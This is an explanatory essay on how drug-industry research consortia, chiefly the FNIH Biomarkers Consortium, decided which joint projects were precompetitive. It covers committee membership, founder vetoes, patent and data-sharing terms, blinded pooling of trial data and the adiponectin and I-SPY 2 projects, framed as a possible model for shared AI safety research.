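# How Drug Research Consortia Decided Which Projects Were Precompetitive, and Whether AI Safety Research Could Do the Same

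## What precompetitive research is and why a committee has to decide

Precompetitive research is research that rivals are willing to do together because the results help all of them without giving any one company's products an advantage. In the drug industry it has included common data formats, methods of safety testing and studies of how diseases develop. Drug companies usually do it through a consortium, a standing body in which several firms run joint projects, usually with public and non-profit partners. A consortium is a public-private partnership if government bodies and companies fund and govern it together. Two prominent examples are the Biomarkers Consortium in the United States and the Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI) in Europe. Both have had to decide which projects competitors could safely share, and the companies that build the most capable AI models now face a similar question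 about safety research.

### How a drug reaches the market

A new drug usually starts with a target: a molecule in the body, most often a protein, that seems to play a part in a disease. Chemists search for a compound that acts on the target, and biologists try it in cells and in animals. If the compound looks safe enough, the company tests it in people. Phase I trials check safety and dose in a small group. Phase II trials test for early signs that the drug works in patients. Phase III trials compare it with a placebo or with existing treatment, commonly in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then submits its results to a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, which decides whether the drug may be sold.

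Most compounds fail somewhere on this path. At ten large companies between 1991 and 2000, about 11 percent of the compounds that entered human trials reached the market, and in cancer only 5 percent did. These figures appear in *Extending the Spectrum of Precompetitive Collaboration in Oncology Research*, the record of a workshop held in February 2010 by the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body. At a second workshop that July, Garry Neil of Johnson & Johnson put the cost of a new drug at $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion and said that one drug in ten pays back its development costs, according to the Institute's *Toward Developing a Cultural, Legal, and Behavioral Framework for Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011). The figures are old, but they show what worried companies as the consortia took shape.

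A biomarker can shorten the path. It is a measurable sign of a biological process, disease or response to treatment, such as the level of a protein in the blood. Some biomarkers give an early hint that a drug is working, long before anyone can count deaths or relapses. Others help identify patients a drug is likely to help. Laura Esserman, who directed a breast cancer centre in San Francisco, told the Institute of Medicine's February workshop that a trial without such a marker may need ten times as many patients and is more likely to miss a real benefit.

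Finding a candidate biomarker is easier than showing that different laboratories get the same reading from the same sample and that the reading tracks the disease or the response to treatment. David Wholley, director of the Biomarkers Consortium, told the same workshop that the scientific literature described more than 1,000 candidate protein markers for cancer, but the FDA had approved only nine.

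### Why rivals gain by pooling work

Drug companies read the same journals and watch one another, so they often pursue the same targets. When one of them abandons a compound, it seldom explains why. Bernard Munos of Eli Lilly told the Institute of Medicine's February workshop that a company may learn early of a problem with a target and keep quiet while its competitors spend heavily to discover the same problem. If five companies each spend $20 million to learn that one target is a dead end, $80 million of the $100 million total is duplicated spending. Aled Edwards, director of the Structural Genomics Consortium, which works out the shapes of proteins, argued that unpublished failures also expose people in later trials to ineffective or even harmful drugs (Institute of Medicine, *Frameworks for Collaboration*, 2011).

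Besides avoiding waste, companies that combine their data can get enough patients to prove that a biomarker works. A single company may have too few in its own trials.

Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, a study of a semiconductor consortium, distinguish two motives for joint research. The first is information sharing, where firms pay once for a result that each would otherwise have bought alone. This can be worthwhile even for results that a firm could have kept secret. The second is coordination, which matters when research leaks to rivals. They represent the leak with a number β between 0 and 1, so that if two firms spend H₁ and H₂ on research, the first gets the benefit of H₁ + βH₂. An agreement to set spending jointly raises the total when β is close to 1, because a firm acting alone has little reason to spend if its rival collects much of the return. The same agreement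 lowers the total when β is close to 0. On this reasoning, coordination helps most with knowledge that is hard to keep secret anyway, such as the basic biology of a disease.

### What companies will share

Each company also weighs the joint gain against what it would give away. A project's competitive sensitivity is how much it would reveal or affect a firm's products, plans or advantage over rivals. Speakers at the Institute of Medicine's February workshop thought companies could share data standards, toxicity findings, models of disease, results from failed trials and even contract language. They expected companies to keep candidate compounds and new chemistry private. Stephen Friend, president of the non-profit Sage Bionetworks, said companies will share what they know about a disease more readily than what they know about a compound's effect on it.

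Even with that rule of thumb, a project's subject is a poor guide to how commercially sensitive it is. For example, a protein in the blood might rise as a disease gets worse. Several companies could agree on how to draw the blood, store it and measure the protein. That standard would be precompetitive, because every firm with a drug for the disease could use it. A project to find out whether the same protein predicts which patients respond to one company's compound would not be precompetitive, though it may use the same samples and laboratory. The result would tell competitors how the compound is doing, and a good result would help its owner win approval and sales. The Biomarkers Consortium drew its line at about this point, declining to validate biomarkers in areas that directly intersect with a specific company's compounds.

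Research isn't precompetitive just because rivals work on it together. Merck and AstraZeneca, for example, each contributed an experimental cancer drug to a joint trial of the combination. Pearl Huang, who arranged the collaboration for Merck, told the workshop that she did not consider it precompetitive, because success would give the two companies a huge advantage over everyone else.

Companies can also overestimate the value of their secrets. Gregory Curt of AstraZeneca recalled that when Merck decided to publish the structure of the protein behind one of its HIV drugs, many people inside Merck thought it was giving away "the keys to the kingdom". By his account, publication did not harm Merck's HIV programme and moved the field forward. This is one story, told in hindsight by someone who favoured sharing, but it suggests that a firm's first reaction to a proposal is weak evidence of the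 risk.

### Why no general rule settles the question

A project's stage of development isn't enough to determine whether it is precompetitive. At the July workshop, Stephen Eck of Eli Lilly suggested that joint work end at clinical proof of concept, the first evidence in patients that a treatment works. Several speakers wanted to make proof of concept itself a joint activity. Eck objected that a drug that succeeded in such a trial would immediately become generic, the Institute of Medicine reports, and nobody would then pay for Phase III. But even Eck's more cautious boundary fails for the blood test, because a company may study which patients respond to its compound well before proof of concept, and that work is sensitive from the first day.

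A harder problem is that the partners in a consortium are in different businesses. The Institute of Medicine's *Requisites for Successful Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011) reports that Aidan Power, a vice president at Pfizer, said at the July workshop that academics, diagnostic companies and drug companies may draw the line in different places. Power also said that Pfizer would have counted chemistry as competitive a few years earlier, but that proposals for consortia covering part of that ground were now attracting interest from drug companies.

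Companies can draw the line between precompetitive and competitive work in very different places. At the same workshop, Marcia Eisenberg of LabCorp, one of the two large US diagnostic companies, said that testing companies often use the same technology, so they compete on how they run, interpret and report a test. They keep many of those details confidential. She saw little harm in sharing much of the information about operating procedures, but expected her legal department to disagree. The shared standard for a blood test is a common tool for a drug company, but it may come close to being the product for a company that sells blood tests.

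University scientists also compete, for grants and for first publication. Thinh Nguyen, a lawyer at Science Commons, which promoted the sharing of research, told the Institute of Medicine's February workshop that academics tend to guard data until they publish and then treat it as open. A company may want to file a patent before anything is published. One partner may therefore want to release results before another is ready.

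So somebody has to determine whose products each project affects. If the companies try to settle this among themselves, a firm that opposes a study of one protein hints that it has plans there. Partly for this reason, consortia often rely on a neutral convener, an organisation without products of its own that hosts the committees, keeps the rules and handles shared data or patents. According to the Institute of Medicine, Eck thought that a neutral third party might have to decide which samples and data should be open and which should stay private. The decision can also have legal consequences, since antitrust law limits what competitors may do together.

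A committee with members from several sectors usually makes such decisions, because it includes people who would notice a conflict that the others had missed. But Friend complained at the February workshop that consortia often run on consensus and settle on the lowest common denominator. Edwards advised people to find one capable person to run a project instead of a committee. His Structural Genomics Consortium could work that way partly because it had fixed its rules in advance, including a firm rule about ownership that replaced much of the deliberation. It sought no patents and released its data without delay. The Institute of Medicine quotes Edwards as saying that if a possible partner disliked this, "we walk away, it takes about two minutes".

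### Agenda, proposal and terms

A consortium can screen research at three points: when it sets the agenda of subjects open to joint work, when it decides whether a proposed project may go ahead, and when it sets the terms for what the partners share and who owns the results.

Christopher Beecher of the University of Michigan limited the agenda of a consortium on human blood plasma to keep disputes out. Pfizer, Bristol-Myers Squibb, Takeda and two other companies paid for the consortium, which aimed to identify every compound present in plasma above a very low concentration. On legal advice, the organisers studied only normal plasma and left out diseased tissue, where a discovery might be worth patenting. According to the Institute of Medicine, Thomas Insel, director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, called this approach a serious barrier to progress and asked what the consortium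 would do when it wanted to study disease. Beecher answered that universities are averse to risk and that the project could not have won funding in a university otherwise. His case shows that a cautious agenda can exclude the most useful work along with the most contentious. IMI also did much of its screening when the agenda was set, with companies writing the research topics before academic teams applied to join.

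Screening each proposal allows finer judgement. A committee that reads each plan can accept the standard for the blood test and reject the study of one company's compound, a distinction it could not make with an agenda that only listed "blood proteins". The Biomarkers Consortium screened proposals this way, approving projects on scientific merit, precompetitive quality and feasibility. But reading proposals takes up committee members' time. Wholley told the Institute of Medicine's February workshop that getting the right people to invest their time was the hardest thing about consortia, harder than finding money.

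Well-chosen terms can make a sensitive project acceptable. Companies that would never pool results on their own experimental drugs may agree to pool results from patients in the same trials who received a placebo. The Critical Path Institute, a US non-profit, ran a consortium for this purpose. Members of its consortia signed an agreement that the data they produced jointly would become public, but the institute let companies limit disclosure at first to encourage them to contribute. Such terms change what competitors can learn from the research, and when, without changing its subject.

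SEMATECH, a semiconductor consortium, had already combined the three. US companies founded it in August 1987 after losing much of their market to Japan. It soon had 14 members, and the Defense Department paid about half of its annual budget of some $200 million. To set the agenda, planners from the future member companies held a series of workshops on technology roadmaps, which became the basis of the first five-year plan, according to Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps* (2004). A committee of the members' chief technical officers or heads of manufacturing oversaw the projects. Under the consortium's terms, a company could patent what it invented there only if it let every member use the invention free of royalties. One engineer arrived with orders from her employer to listen, say nothing and lock her file cabinet, but *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a review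 by the GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, found that in many cases the members had been protecting similar secrets. Members were still slow to agree on the agenda. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) that some had expected next-generation technology and others joint research on manufacturing. In 1989 SEMATECH moved money towards the suppliers of manufacturing equipment, whose machines all the members needed. Economists disagree about how much duplication it prevented. An earlier study by Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that members spent slightly less on research than they otherwise would have, and took this as a sign of less repeated work. Flamm and Wang reply that coordination can also lower spending when little research leaks between firms, so the fall alone doesn't show why members spent less. They give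 more weight to the members' decision to keep paying, at higher levels than before, after federal money ended in 1996.

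## 2004 to 2010: how the Biomarkers Consortium built its committees

The Biomarkers Consortium develops biomarkers and tests whether they are reliable enough for drug trials, medical care and regulators' decisions. It started in October 2006, after talks among the FDA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA). NIH is the US government's medical research agency, and PhRMA is the trade association of the large drug companies. A charity, the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH), manages and staffs the consortium.

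### The negotiations

NIH, the FDA and drug companies wanted better biomarkers for different reasons. Shawnmarie Mayrand-Chung, who directed NIH's part in the consortium, explained them in *The Biomarkers Consortium*, an article from about the end of 2008. NIH could use biomarkers to connect findings in animals with disease in people. The FDA could decide faster, and compare drugs for the same disease more easily, if companies all used markers that scientists had agreed on. Companies could run smaller and shorter trials and abandon fewer drugs because harm was discovered late.

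In 2004 the FDA launched the Critical Path Initiative, challenging drug companies to cut the time and cost of bringing a drug to market and stressing biomarkers as a way to do so. David Wholley (2010) put that time at 12 to 15 years in *Precompetitive Collaboration in Biomedicine*, his slides for the Institute of Medicine's February workshop.

Elias Zerhouni, then director of NIH, brought together key people from the FDA, NIH and the trade association PhRMA in 2004 and 2005, according to *The Art of Managing Complex Collaborations* (Knight, Cutcher-Gershenfeld and Mittleman, 2015), which draws on interviews with 36 senior leaders of the consortium about its history. According to NIH's *Advisor* (2008), a newsletter on partnerships, the idea began with PhRMA. Both accounts may be right, since PhRMA could have proposed the consortium and Zerhouni could have called the meetings.

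Senior staff from the founding organisations formed an organising committee and consulted lawyers when needed. Over several months and many meetings, they worked out the goals and a structure that each organisation could accept. The first executive committee ratified the structure without significant change, according to Mayrand-Chung. She thought the talks succeeded because all the founders were committed to having a consortium and so kept going when agreement was slow.

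Lawyers and senior staff for FNIH, NIH, the FDA, PhRMA and the Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO), the trade association for biotechnology firms, also negotiated general policies in advance on patents and data sharing, antitrust, grants and contracts, confidentiality, and conflicts of interest. Each project then needed only its own specific terms. However, the Institute of Medicine reports that when Garry Neil of Johnson & Johnson, who sat on the executive committee, was asked at the July 2010 workshop what he would do differently, he said he would put more emphasis on the science and less on the legal side, and would define the research topics at the start.

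The founders announced the consortium at a press conference on 5 October 2006. The following week Anna Barker, a senior official at the National Cancer Institute (part of NIH), wrote in an article, *The Biomarkers Consortium*, that the consortium's funding members had committed $1.2 million by the time of the announcement. These members included seven large drug companies and two patient charities. By February 2010 the consortium had 52 contributing members, 22 of them companies and 30 non-profit organisations.

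### Why FNIH became the neutral convener

Congress established FNIH in 1990 to support NIH's work, and the foundation incorporated in 1996. Because it is outside the government, it could ask companies for money directly and award its own grants and contracts. It had no drugs to sell, and it had already worked with competing drug companies on the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a study of brain scans and other markers that 20 companies eventually joined.

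Companies needed a host partly because of antitrust law. Neil told a biotechnology conference in 2008 that validating biomarkers would be hard without the consortium "because of antitrust, the need to involve lawyers and so on" (BioWorld, 2008). FNIH's lawyers could review each agreement, and its staff could handle raw data that competitors should not see. Knight and colleagues credit FNIH's dedicated staff with keeping projects moving. In their view, a base outside both government and industry made agencies more agile and companies more deliberate.

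FNIH was neutral among drug companies, but less clearly neutral between industry and government. Its purpose was to support NIH, and the NIH director and FDA commissioner sat on its board ex officio. In 2008 NIH lent Mayrand-Chung to FNIH part-time as a senior adviser to the consortium. These ties probably helped the agencies trust the foundation, but they also meant a company in dispute with NIH would be taking its complaint to an organisation that existed to help NIH.

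### What the founders meant by precompetitive

The consortium's structure was based on the premise that all its activities would be precompetitive. Mayrand-Chung explained that this meant aiming to produce new knowledge for the public, not patents or other intellectual property. Companies could later use that knowledge to develop their own tests and other products.

The premise described an aim and did not forbid patents. Under the Biomarkers Consortium's undated *General Intellectual Property and Data Sharing Principles*, a company or university could patent an invention it made in a project, but had to let the rest of the project team use it for free and grant research licences to outsiders. SEMATECH had a similar rule for its members. Participants in the Biomarkers Consortium also kept the patents and data they already owned, and licensed them to the team only for the project.

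A promise to publish doesn't make a project fully precompetitive. If a study showed which patients respond to one company's drug, that company would get most of the benefit even if everyone could read the results.

For such cases, the consortium had a rule excluding work on biomarkers in areas that directly intersect with a specific company's compounds. The rule appears in the Institute of Medicine's account of Wholley's talk in February 2010, but not in the consortium's written principles on patents and data.

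Much depends on the word "directly". Companies pay to validate a biomarker because they expect to use it with their drugs, so a ban on any overlap would have left the consortium with almost nothing to do. In practice, whether a project would benefit one company or several seems to have mattered. The consortium's study of adiponectin, a protein in the blood, used results on diabetes drugs from four companies. Wholley said that no single company stood to be the sole beneficiary of I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial that would test several companies' experimental drugs. This test is looser than the exclusion rule suggests, and a committee has to use judgement to apply it.

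### The executive committee

The executive committee sets the consortium's policies and gives final approval to project plans. Wholley listed 14 members in February 2010.

| Seats | Members |
|---|---|
| Chair (1) | Charles Sanders, FNIH |
| NIH (3) | The directors of three institutes: Thomas Insel (mental health), John Niederhuber (cancer) and Lawrence Tabak (dental research) |
| FDA (2) | ShaAvhree Buckman, Office of Translational Science; Janet Woodcock, Center for Drug Evaluation and Research |
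| Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (1) | Barry Straube |
| Industry (4) | Stephen Eck, Eli Lilly; Gary Herman, Merck; Garry Neil, Johnson & Johnson; Sara Radcliffe, BIO |
| FNIH board (2) | Steve Paul, Eli Lilly; Ellen Sigal, Friends of Cancer Research |
| Public (1) | Mary Woolley, Research!America |

Six of the 14 members worked for the federal government. One of them came from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs public health insurance and so has an interest in which tests are worth paying for. Industry had four seats. Paul sat for the board of FNIH, the neutral convener, but he worked for Eli Lilly, which also had one of the industry seats. That brought the number of members from companies or their trade associations to five. By March 2011 Paul had left Lilly and the FDA had gained a third seat, for the head of its medical devices centre, according to slides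 in the PROOF Centre's *Building Consortia for Enhanced Predictive, Diagnostic, and Therapeutic Care* (2011).

No member came from a university. Sigal led an advocacy group for cancer research, and Woolley led one for medical research in general. Nobody on the list worked for PhRMA itself, although the founders had a right to be represented on every committee and project team. The company executives presumably represented it.

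The committee could also rewrite the consortium's rules, and did so early on. Members of one project team, from the FDA and from industry, asked whether they could consult colleagues in their own organisations, which the original confidentiality policy prevented. Knight and colleagues report that the executive committee quickly drew up a new agreement for the whole consortium, so that members could use their organisations' knowledge as well as their own. The change probably made conflicts easier to spot, because one scientist at a large company may not know about every compound it is developing. However, it also let more people at each company learn what the consortium was planning.

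### The steering committees and project teams

Four steering committees worked under the executive committee, covering cancer, metabolic disorders, inflammation and immunity, and neuroscience. According to the Institute of Medicine, each had 20 to 30 members, with equal representation from NIH, the FDA, industry and academia. Project teams of 8 to 10 people, with balanced representation from all sectors, carried out the research.

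The membership of the Cancer Steering Committee did not fit this description. Wholley's slides name 40 people:

| Sector | Seats | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 21 | 52.5% |
| Universities, cancer centres and a national laboratory | 8 | 20% |
| NIH (all from the National Cancer Institute) | 4 | 10% |
| FDA | 3 | 7.5% |
| Non-profit organisations | 4 | 10% |

Companies held 21 of the committee's 40 seats, a narrow majority and about twice what they would have had if NIH, the FDA, industry and academia had equal shares. Pfizer had four members, as many as the National Cancer Institute and one more than the FDA. AstraZeneca had two. The leadership was split more evenly, with Barker of the National Cancer Institute and David Parkinson of Nodality, a small biotechnology company, as co-chairs. The other three committees may have had a different balance.

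One practical reason to include so many companies was that each was a possible funder. Member organisations paid the consortium's basic costs, but each project needed separate funding, and any company could refuse to contribute. Wholley told the February workshop that he hoped the companies on steering committees and project teams would be the ones interested in the work. Having more companies also gave the committee more people who could spot a conflict with their own company's compounds.

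A committee with a company majority is likely to favour the questions that companies want answered, and it protects some kinds of company better than others. Knight and colleagues explain that drug companies could treat biomarkers as precompetitive because they saw them as tools outside their core business. Biomarkers are closer to the core business of firms that sell tests or laboratory services. Two such firms, Covance Central Laboratory Services and TriPath Oncology, which developed cancer tests, each had one member on the cancer committee, while drug companies had most of the industry seats.

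Insel, who sat on the executive committee, said at the July 2010 workshop that there had also been questions about whether industry representatives could speak for their companies. He described a clash of cultures in which academics looked for papers, industry representatives looked for products and NIH staff argued about the effect on public health. Knight and colleagues found that commitment was hardest to get when a company's representative was junior or sat on only one of the consortium's committees. Some companies dealt with this by creating an internal forum, with its own protected budget, to review proposals. Their scientists could then come to a steering committee with a better idea of what the company would support.

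### Five stages from idea to launch

A project passed through five stages: an initial idea, an approved concept, a full plan, an approved project and a launch. A university laboratory's proposal for a shared standard for measuring a protein in the blood, for example, would have started as an initial idea.

The laboratory would start by submitting its idea. Anyone could submit one, including patient advocates and members of the public. The consortium could also publish a request for proposals, and from January 2008 its committees looked for ideas themselves.

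The steering committee for the disease would then decide on a project concept, the short first proposal. In Wholley's outline of the process, the committee applied the consortium's three tests at this stage: scientific merit, precompetitive quality and feasibility. Members would ask whether the protein tracked the disease, whether a standard method would mainly help one company, and whether anyone had enough blood samples.

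The steering and executive committees apparently shared the decision on which concepts to approve, at least for some projects. NIH reported in 2008 that the executive committee had approved about a dozen concepts, and the consortium's written principles refer to a review of concepts by both committees.

The Cancer Steering Committee ranked concepts by its own criteria. It asked whether a biomarker fitted the biology of how cancers progress, whether measuring it could make a difference, and whether doctors could feasibly measure it. It also considered how feasible it would be to evaluate the marker and turn it into a commercial product. Even for a precompetitive body, this last criterion follows from the founding premise, because a public result helps patients only if some company later develops a test from it. None of these criteria concerned competitive sensitivity, so they helped the committee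 choose among concepts but not decide which were safe for rivals to share.

If the concept passed, the steering committee and a project team would write a full plan. This was the stage for the research protocol, budget, timetable, protection of patients, patents, data sharing and legal review. The Biomarkers Consortium's principles set out what the team had to settle:

- Members had to disclose any patents or patent applications that the project was likely to need, or that relied on data it would share. They had to do this as soon as the patents became material to the discussion, and at the latest when the plan went to the executive committee.
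- The team had to agree who would own new data and inventions, and FNIH's lawyers had to check the agreement for antitrust problems.
- If several companies supplied existing data, the team had to combine the data as far as antitrust rules required and analyse them in that form. It was also expected to remove the names of the companies they came from.
- The plan had to say which results would become public, when and how.

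The finished plan went to the executive committee, which made a final check of its quality and had to authorise the project before it could begin. Funders decided at the same stage whether to pay. In February 2010 the committee approved a plan for research on brain imaging and pain, but a year later the consortium expected to stop work on it because too few funders were interested. The PROOF Centre slides show that by then the process included an early check for possible funders. Once a project had approval and money, the project team signed the contracts and managed the work.

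This order saved lawyers from negotiating over patents for a concept that scientists were about to reject. But it also meant that the steering committee could decide a project was precompetitive before it knew who held the relevant patents. In the example, a company on the committee might have applied for a patent on one way of measuring the protein. If nobody raised this at the concept stage, the committee could approve the project as a common standard and discover months later that one member had a claim on it. The full plan gave the team and the lawyers a chance to correct such a mistake, for instance by asking for a free licence. By then, though, people had invested time in the project and had more reason to repair it than to drop it.

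The early decision relied heavily on what members knew and were willing to mention. The rules required companies to list their patents. Plans to develop a drug are harder to list, and the written principles did not require members to reveal their unpublished compounds. A company that objected to a project to protect such a compound might reveal it by objecting.

### The founding-partner veto

Any founding partner could stop any project for any reason. Knight and colleagues describe this veto as crucial to getting the parties to work together. With a veto, each founder knew that the others could not force it into a project, and every approved project had at least the acceptance of all the founders.

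Knight and colleagues conclude that the government needed the veto more than companies did, even though companies had secrets to protect. NIH and the FDA could not act, or appear to act, against their missions or federal priorities. A company could stay out of a project it disliked by declining to fund it, but a federal agency would still be associated with the project because its name was on the whole consortium. The FDA, for example, might later have to judge a drug based on a biomarker that the consortium had endorsed.

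In 2008, NIH had described a narrower veto, which let a founder block a concept or plan that it perceived to be outside its own mission or the consortium's. The difference may not have mattered much, because each founder judged for itself whether a project fell outside its mission. Still, a founder that had to give such a reason would find it harder to block a project simply because it threatened a product.

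The sources also disagree about who the founders were. The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health's *Founding Partners* page names FNIH, NIH, the FDA and PhRMA, and credits the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services and BIO only with helping to organise the consortium. The Institute of Medicine counted both as founders. FNIH is probably the better authority on its own consortium, and NIH's newsletter also left them out. If FNIH's list is right, biotechnology firms had no veto through BIO, their association, and universities and patient groups had no veto either.

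Individual drug companies had no veto either. The veto belonged to PhRMA, so a company that wanted to stop a project would have had to persuade an association of its competitors. It therefore protected the industry better than it protected a single firm with a sensitive compound. Such a firm's main protections were the exclusion rule, its own scientists on the steering committee and its freedom to withhold money and data.

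No founder had used the veto by 2015, nine years after the launch, so the power did not paralyse the consortium, which is a reasonable fear when several parties can each block a decision. But the veto may still have influenced which projects went ahead. People who knew that a founder could stop a project may have consulted it early, rewritten the parts it disliked or never submitted the idea. A founder may also have preferred to raise doubts in committee, where an objection causes less offence than a formal veto. A count of vetoes can't distinguish these possibilities from simple agreement. A record of the proposals that people withdrew or changed, with their reasons, would be much more informative.

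The 2015 study is also partly an insider's account. Barbara Mittleman, one of its three authors, had directed NIH's Public-Private Partnership Program, which helped draft the consortium's policies. When the study appeared, she was a vice president at Nodality. David Parkinson, also of Nodality, had co-chaired the Cancer Steering Committee. Mittleman's experience gives good reason to trust the study on how the veto worked and why the agencies wanted it. But all 36 interviews were with senior leaders of the consortium, who had less reason to dwell on its failures than scientists whose proposals it had rejected.

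## 2007 to 2026: what the Biomarkers Consortium approved and how its tests changed

The Biomarkers Consortium's executive committee approved its first two projects in 2007. One tested whether a type of scan could show how lung cancers and lymphomas were responding to treatment. The other tested whether adiponectin, a protein in the blood, could show early that a diabetes drug was working. *The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health Biomarkers Consortium* (Menetski, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2019) lists both in a table of 30 approved projects. The adiponectin project finished first, and its participants described in some detail how four rivals pooled results on their own drugs.

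### Four companies pool their diabetes trials

Doctors usually judge a diabetes drug by HbA1c, the share of a patient's haemoglobin that has sugar attached to it. HbA1c reflects blood sugar over the preceding weeks and months, so a change can take up to three months to appear. Fat cells release adiponectin, and its level tends to rise in patients who take PPAR agonists, a class of diabetes drugs. If an early rise predicted a later fall in HbA1c, a company could find out sooner whether a PPAR agonist worked. John Wagner of Merck, who led the consortium's adiponectin project, wrote in his slides, *FNIH Biomarkers Consortium Adiponectin Project*, that a number of companies had studied PPAR agonists, but each kept its own data and they had published relatively little.

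The concept reached the consortium in 2007. The Metabolic Disorders Steering Committee approved it, and GSK, Lilly, Merck and Roche searched their files for trials with usable data. A project team wrote the full plan, which the executive committee approved the same year. The companies had to agree on how to share the data, and Wagner recalled that a uniform plan that satisfied the lawyers was difficult to negotiate. The team presented its results to the American Diabetes Association in June 2009, and *Clinical Pharmacology and Therapeutics* published them that December. The work took at least two years, even though the companies had finished all the trials before it began.

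The companies supplied results on about 2,000 patients from Phase II trials. FNIH's *Biomarkers Consortium Completes First Project* (2010) reports that Quintiles, a company that runs trials for drug makers, held the pooled database. A Quintiles statistician and one at the NIH institute for diabetes research analysed the data in parallel to check each other's work. The project team, which included scientists from all four companies, then reviewed the results.

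The pooled data were blinded, which apparently meant that the company, and therefore the compound, behind each result was hidden.

The main analysis compared changes in the first six to eight weeks of treatment with the change in HbA1c after 24 to 52 weeks. The team ran the same analysis on fasting glucose, a routine measure of blood sugar.

| Measure | Adiponectin | Fasting glucose |
|---|---|---|
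| Correlation between early change and later change in HbA1c | −0.21 | 0.49 |
| Area under the curve for predicting which patients respond | 0.79 | 0.82 |

A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The minus sign means that adiponectin tended to rise in patients whose HbA1c later fell, as the team would have expected. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, which is about 4 percent for adiponectin and 24 percent for glucose. The result for adiponectin was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.0001), but with data on so many patients, even a weak relationship can produce a p-value that low.

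To calculate the area under the curve, the team counted a patient as a responder if HbA1c fell by at least 0.7 percentage points. The area under the curve is the probability that the statistical model gives a randomly chosen responder a higher score than a randomly chosen non-responder. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The adiponectin model ranked about four in five such pairs correctly. These models used each patient's starting level as well as the early change, which may explain why adiponectin came closer to glucose on this measure than on the correlation.

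FNIH announced that the study had confirmed adiponectin as a robust predictor. The relationship held up in the pooled data and was specific to PPAR agonists; adiponectin did not predict the response to other drugs such as metformin. But fasting glucose, which doctors already measured, predicted the response slightly better on one measure and much better on the other. Wagner reported no result for a model that combined the two, which would have shown whether adiponectin added anything to glucose. FNIH also stressed that adiponectin could predict the response in as little as six weeks. The data contained no earlier measurements, so the study couldn't show whether adiponectin gives a usable signal sooner. In 2019, Menetski and colleagues listed citations in other publications as the project's highest accomplishment, which ranked below use in clinical practice or drug development.

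### What blinding protected and what it cost

Without blinding, a company could have learned from the pooled data that a rival's compound lowered blood sugar less than its own did, or worked only at a high dose. Blinding also helped the consortium comply with antitrust law, which was why its rules called for combined data without company names.

The main scientific drawback of blinding the data was the loss of information about dose. To learn whether a higher dose raises adiponectin further, a statistician has to compare patients on different doses of the same compound. Without knowing the compound, the statistician can't tell 10 milligrams of a strong drug from 10 milligrams of a weak one. Wagner listed difficulty in specifying the dose response among the limits of blinded data. Labeling the compounds with code letters might have preserved some of this information, but only four companies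 were in the project, so their scientists could probably have guessed which compound was which.

Using old trials caused other weaknesses. For example, the companies had measured adiponectin with different laboratory methods, and it was not always obvious how to define a variable consistently across trials. Wagner's remedy was to run a new study where needed.

Later projects could reuse the data-sharing and confidentiality agreements, which the consortium kept as a template. Some companies also became willing to share more. According to *Critical Biomarkers Emerging From 'Not-So-Sexy' Science* (Borfitz, 2019), six companies contributed raw data from 12 of their Phase III trials to Vol-PACT, a project to find better ways to measure tumours on scans. Merck's contribution included images from trials of pembrolizumab, one of its most important cancer drugs. The subject probably helped, because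 Vol-PACT studied how to measure a tumour, while the adiponectin project examined how patients respond to a class of drugs that all four of its companies had studied.

### The committees start choosing projects

Until January 2008, the consortium took its projects exclusively from outside applications. The executive committee then added a second route, in which the steering committees looked for what it called high-impact biomarker projects. Mayrand-Chung explained that the aim was to find projects that every sector would champion and support. She set out seven criteria:

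| Criterion | What the project should do |
|---|---|
| Important | Meet a significant medical or scientific need, with a potentially large effect on public health |
| Translational | Bring a significant improvement in how drugs or tests are developed, approved or used in care |
| Transformational | Fill a critical gap in how biomarkers are validated, or change how people develop and use them |
| Feasible | Have goals it can probably reach in a set time, ideally regulatory acceptance of a biomarker within three years |
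| Practical | Use existing samples, data and staff where possible |
| Fundable | Be able to raise the money and support it needs |
| Collaborative | Benefit uniquely from having several sectors involved, and be workable under the consortium's policies |

None of these criteria directly concerned the products of competing companies. "Collaborative" came closest, because the consortium's policies covered patents and antitrust. "Fundable" may have mattered more in practice, because a project that mainly helped one company would have had trouble raising money from that company's rivals.

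The change also reduced how much of the screening outsiders could see. When a university submits a concept and the committee turns it down, there is at least a proposal and a decision. When committee members develop the ideas themselves, a company's scientist can steer the discussion away from a sensitive protein before anyone writes a concept. This saves work on proposals that would fail anyway, but it leaves no record of the company's objection. Members may also judge their own ideas less strictly than outsiders' ideas.

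### I-SPY 2 and the limits of the exclusion rule

I-SPY 2, a trial of several companies' unapproved breast cancer drugs, was one of the high-impact projects. Menetski and colleagues date its launch to 2007 in their text and its approval to 2010 in their table. The later date is more plausible, since Mayrand-Chung wrote that the plan was still being prepared around the end of 2008. Mahajan and Gupta (2010), in *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development*, put the launch in March 2010.

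Patients in the trial received drugs before surgery, so doctors could see how each tumour responded. Every patient received standard chemotherapy, and some also received an experimental drug. Surgeons then removed the remaining tissue, and the main measure of success was whether it was free of cancer. Wholley said in February 2010 that the trial would test up to 12 drugs.

Biomarkers determined which drug a patient was likely to receive. If patients whose tumours had a certain profile did well on drug A, the next patient with that profile would be more likely to get it. A successful drug would leave the trial with data on how well it worked for each profile. Its owner could then run a Phase III trial with hundreds of patients instead of thousands.

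Three terms made this acceptable to the consortium:

- No single company stood to be the sole beneficiary.
- Companies kept their existing patents. The owner of a biomarker or test licensed it for use in the trial, and the owner of a drug kept all its rights to the drug.
- FNIH managed the rights to new inventions as a trusted third party. The inventor would grant FNIH an exclusive licence, and FNIH would then obtain the patents, license them to interested firms and return a fair share of the royalties.

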